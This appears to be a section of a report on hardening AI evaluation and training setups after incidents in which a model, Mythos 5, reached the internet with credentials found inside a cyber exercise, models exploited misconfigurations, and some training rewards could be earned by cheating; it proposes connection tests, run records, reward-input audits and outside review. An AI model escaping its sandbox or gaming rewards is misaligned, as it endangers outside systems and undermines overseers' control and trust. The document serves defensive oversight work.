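| Test connections | Verification of isolation before each cyber evaluation | A test from every machine in the exercise, using every credential available there |
| Record settings | An agreed specification for training environments | An automatic record for every run, used to write the prompt |
| Audit reward inputs | Review and re-certification of training environments | Sampling by environment, and tests that alter the reasoning |
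| Give outsiders access | An agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents | Regular access to test environments and reward inputs |

An evaluator should check the system's connections first, because an open connection can harm outsiders within minutes. She should try to reach the internet by each available route from the machine the model will use, and confirm that every attempt fails. She should also run the same test on a machine with internet access, where it should succeed, because a broken test would fail to connect even if a route were open.

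Testing for internet access only from the starting machine may not be enough. Mythos 5 gained internet access by using credentials it found within the exercise, so a test without those credentials might have found no connection. An evaluator can reduce this risk by repeating the test from every machine in the simulated network, using whatever access the exercise makes available there.

Anthropic's rules for cyber evaluations call for a sealed environment by default, whose only outside connection is to the model's interface. Anthropic has resumed its external evaluations under these rules and also follows them internally. Testers should also ask the model to try to escape and to report any success. This test should take place under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. Testers should confirm that each exercise can be solved, because a model given an impossible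 task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere.

Environments other than Irregular's also needed tests. When Anthropic scanned recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. In an August update, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of models hacking third parties during its own evaluations.

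Anthropic now wants prompts to state what is in and out of scope, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open, which would make the claim false. Instructions only work if the model obeys them, so Anthropic has also added a classifier that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

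### Record settings automatically

Irregular's environment did not match Anthropic's prompt because nothing ensured that it would. A program could prevent this by recording the model version, safeguards, network rules and connection test result before each run. It could then generate the prompt's sentence about internet access from that record, and block the run if the test result contradicted the rules.

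With a record of each run's connections, an investigator could list every run with an open connection instead of asking AI agents to search for them. The record should include what the program measured as well as what someone configured, because a rule that blocks one route may leave open another that the designer forgot.

Anthropic's August rules require verification but do not mention an automatic record of this kind, so for evaluations it is still a proposal. The company has made partial progress on training. It traced the exposed reasoning to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments, froze changes to those environments for about a month in April, and rebuilt the software. Environments and reward functions must now follow an agreed specification, with technical measures to reduce accidental exposure.

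### Audit what the reward code receives

An auditor needs to inspect the input a reward function actually receives, because a specification describes only what it should receive. The simplest check is to open the exact input for one episode from each environment and search it for the model's reasoning. The auditor can do this with trial episodes before training starts and repeat it during training.

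Redwood also proposes an automated test. A program takes a finished episode, changes only the chain of thought, and scores the episode again. If the score changes by more than it does when an unchanged episode is scored twice, the chain of thought is influencing the reward. Developers could run this test on thousands of episodes without anyone reading them.

The two checks can give different results. A reward function might receive the reasoning but ignore it in the episodes tested. Inspecting the function's input would then show that it receives the reasoning, but altering the reasoning would not change the score.

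During its freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It reinstated them only after repairs and now requires re-certification before a repaired environment enters another training run. It also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use. Auditors could estimate how often this happens by having a second person re-examine a random sample of the dismissed warnings.

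### Give outside evaluators access

An outside reviewer who has only the developer's report may repeat its errors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and other material. METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted risk report on Opus 4.6 in March, about a month before Anthropic disclosed the 8% error that had affected the model. Unredacted text includes what a developer chose to withhold, but it still omits anything the developer failed to notice or write down.

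The terms of access still vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal August report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers expect later reviews to have different terms.

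The investigation of the four incidents has much broader terms. Anthropic was discussing a review with METR in July, and by 9 September the two had signed an initial eight-week agreement, with an option to extend it. METR can read transcripts outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. A reviewer who saw only the runs Anthropic selected could not tell whether Anthropic's searches had missed others. The prospect of the review had already been useful, because gathering material for an outsider led staff to the fourth incident.

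METR appears not to have published findings on the incidents by early November. On 5 November, it did publish a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as separate from the investigation. For that study, METR received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could publish about its estimates. Anthropic has also promised to embed outside evaluators in the company under a separate arrangement.

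An embedded evaluator should be able to choose environments at random, run her own connection tests from inside them, and inspect the inputs to their reward functions. She also needs the right to publish how many environments she checked and what faults she found, because a finding of no exposure is much weaker evidence after 100 episodes than after 30,000.
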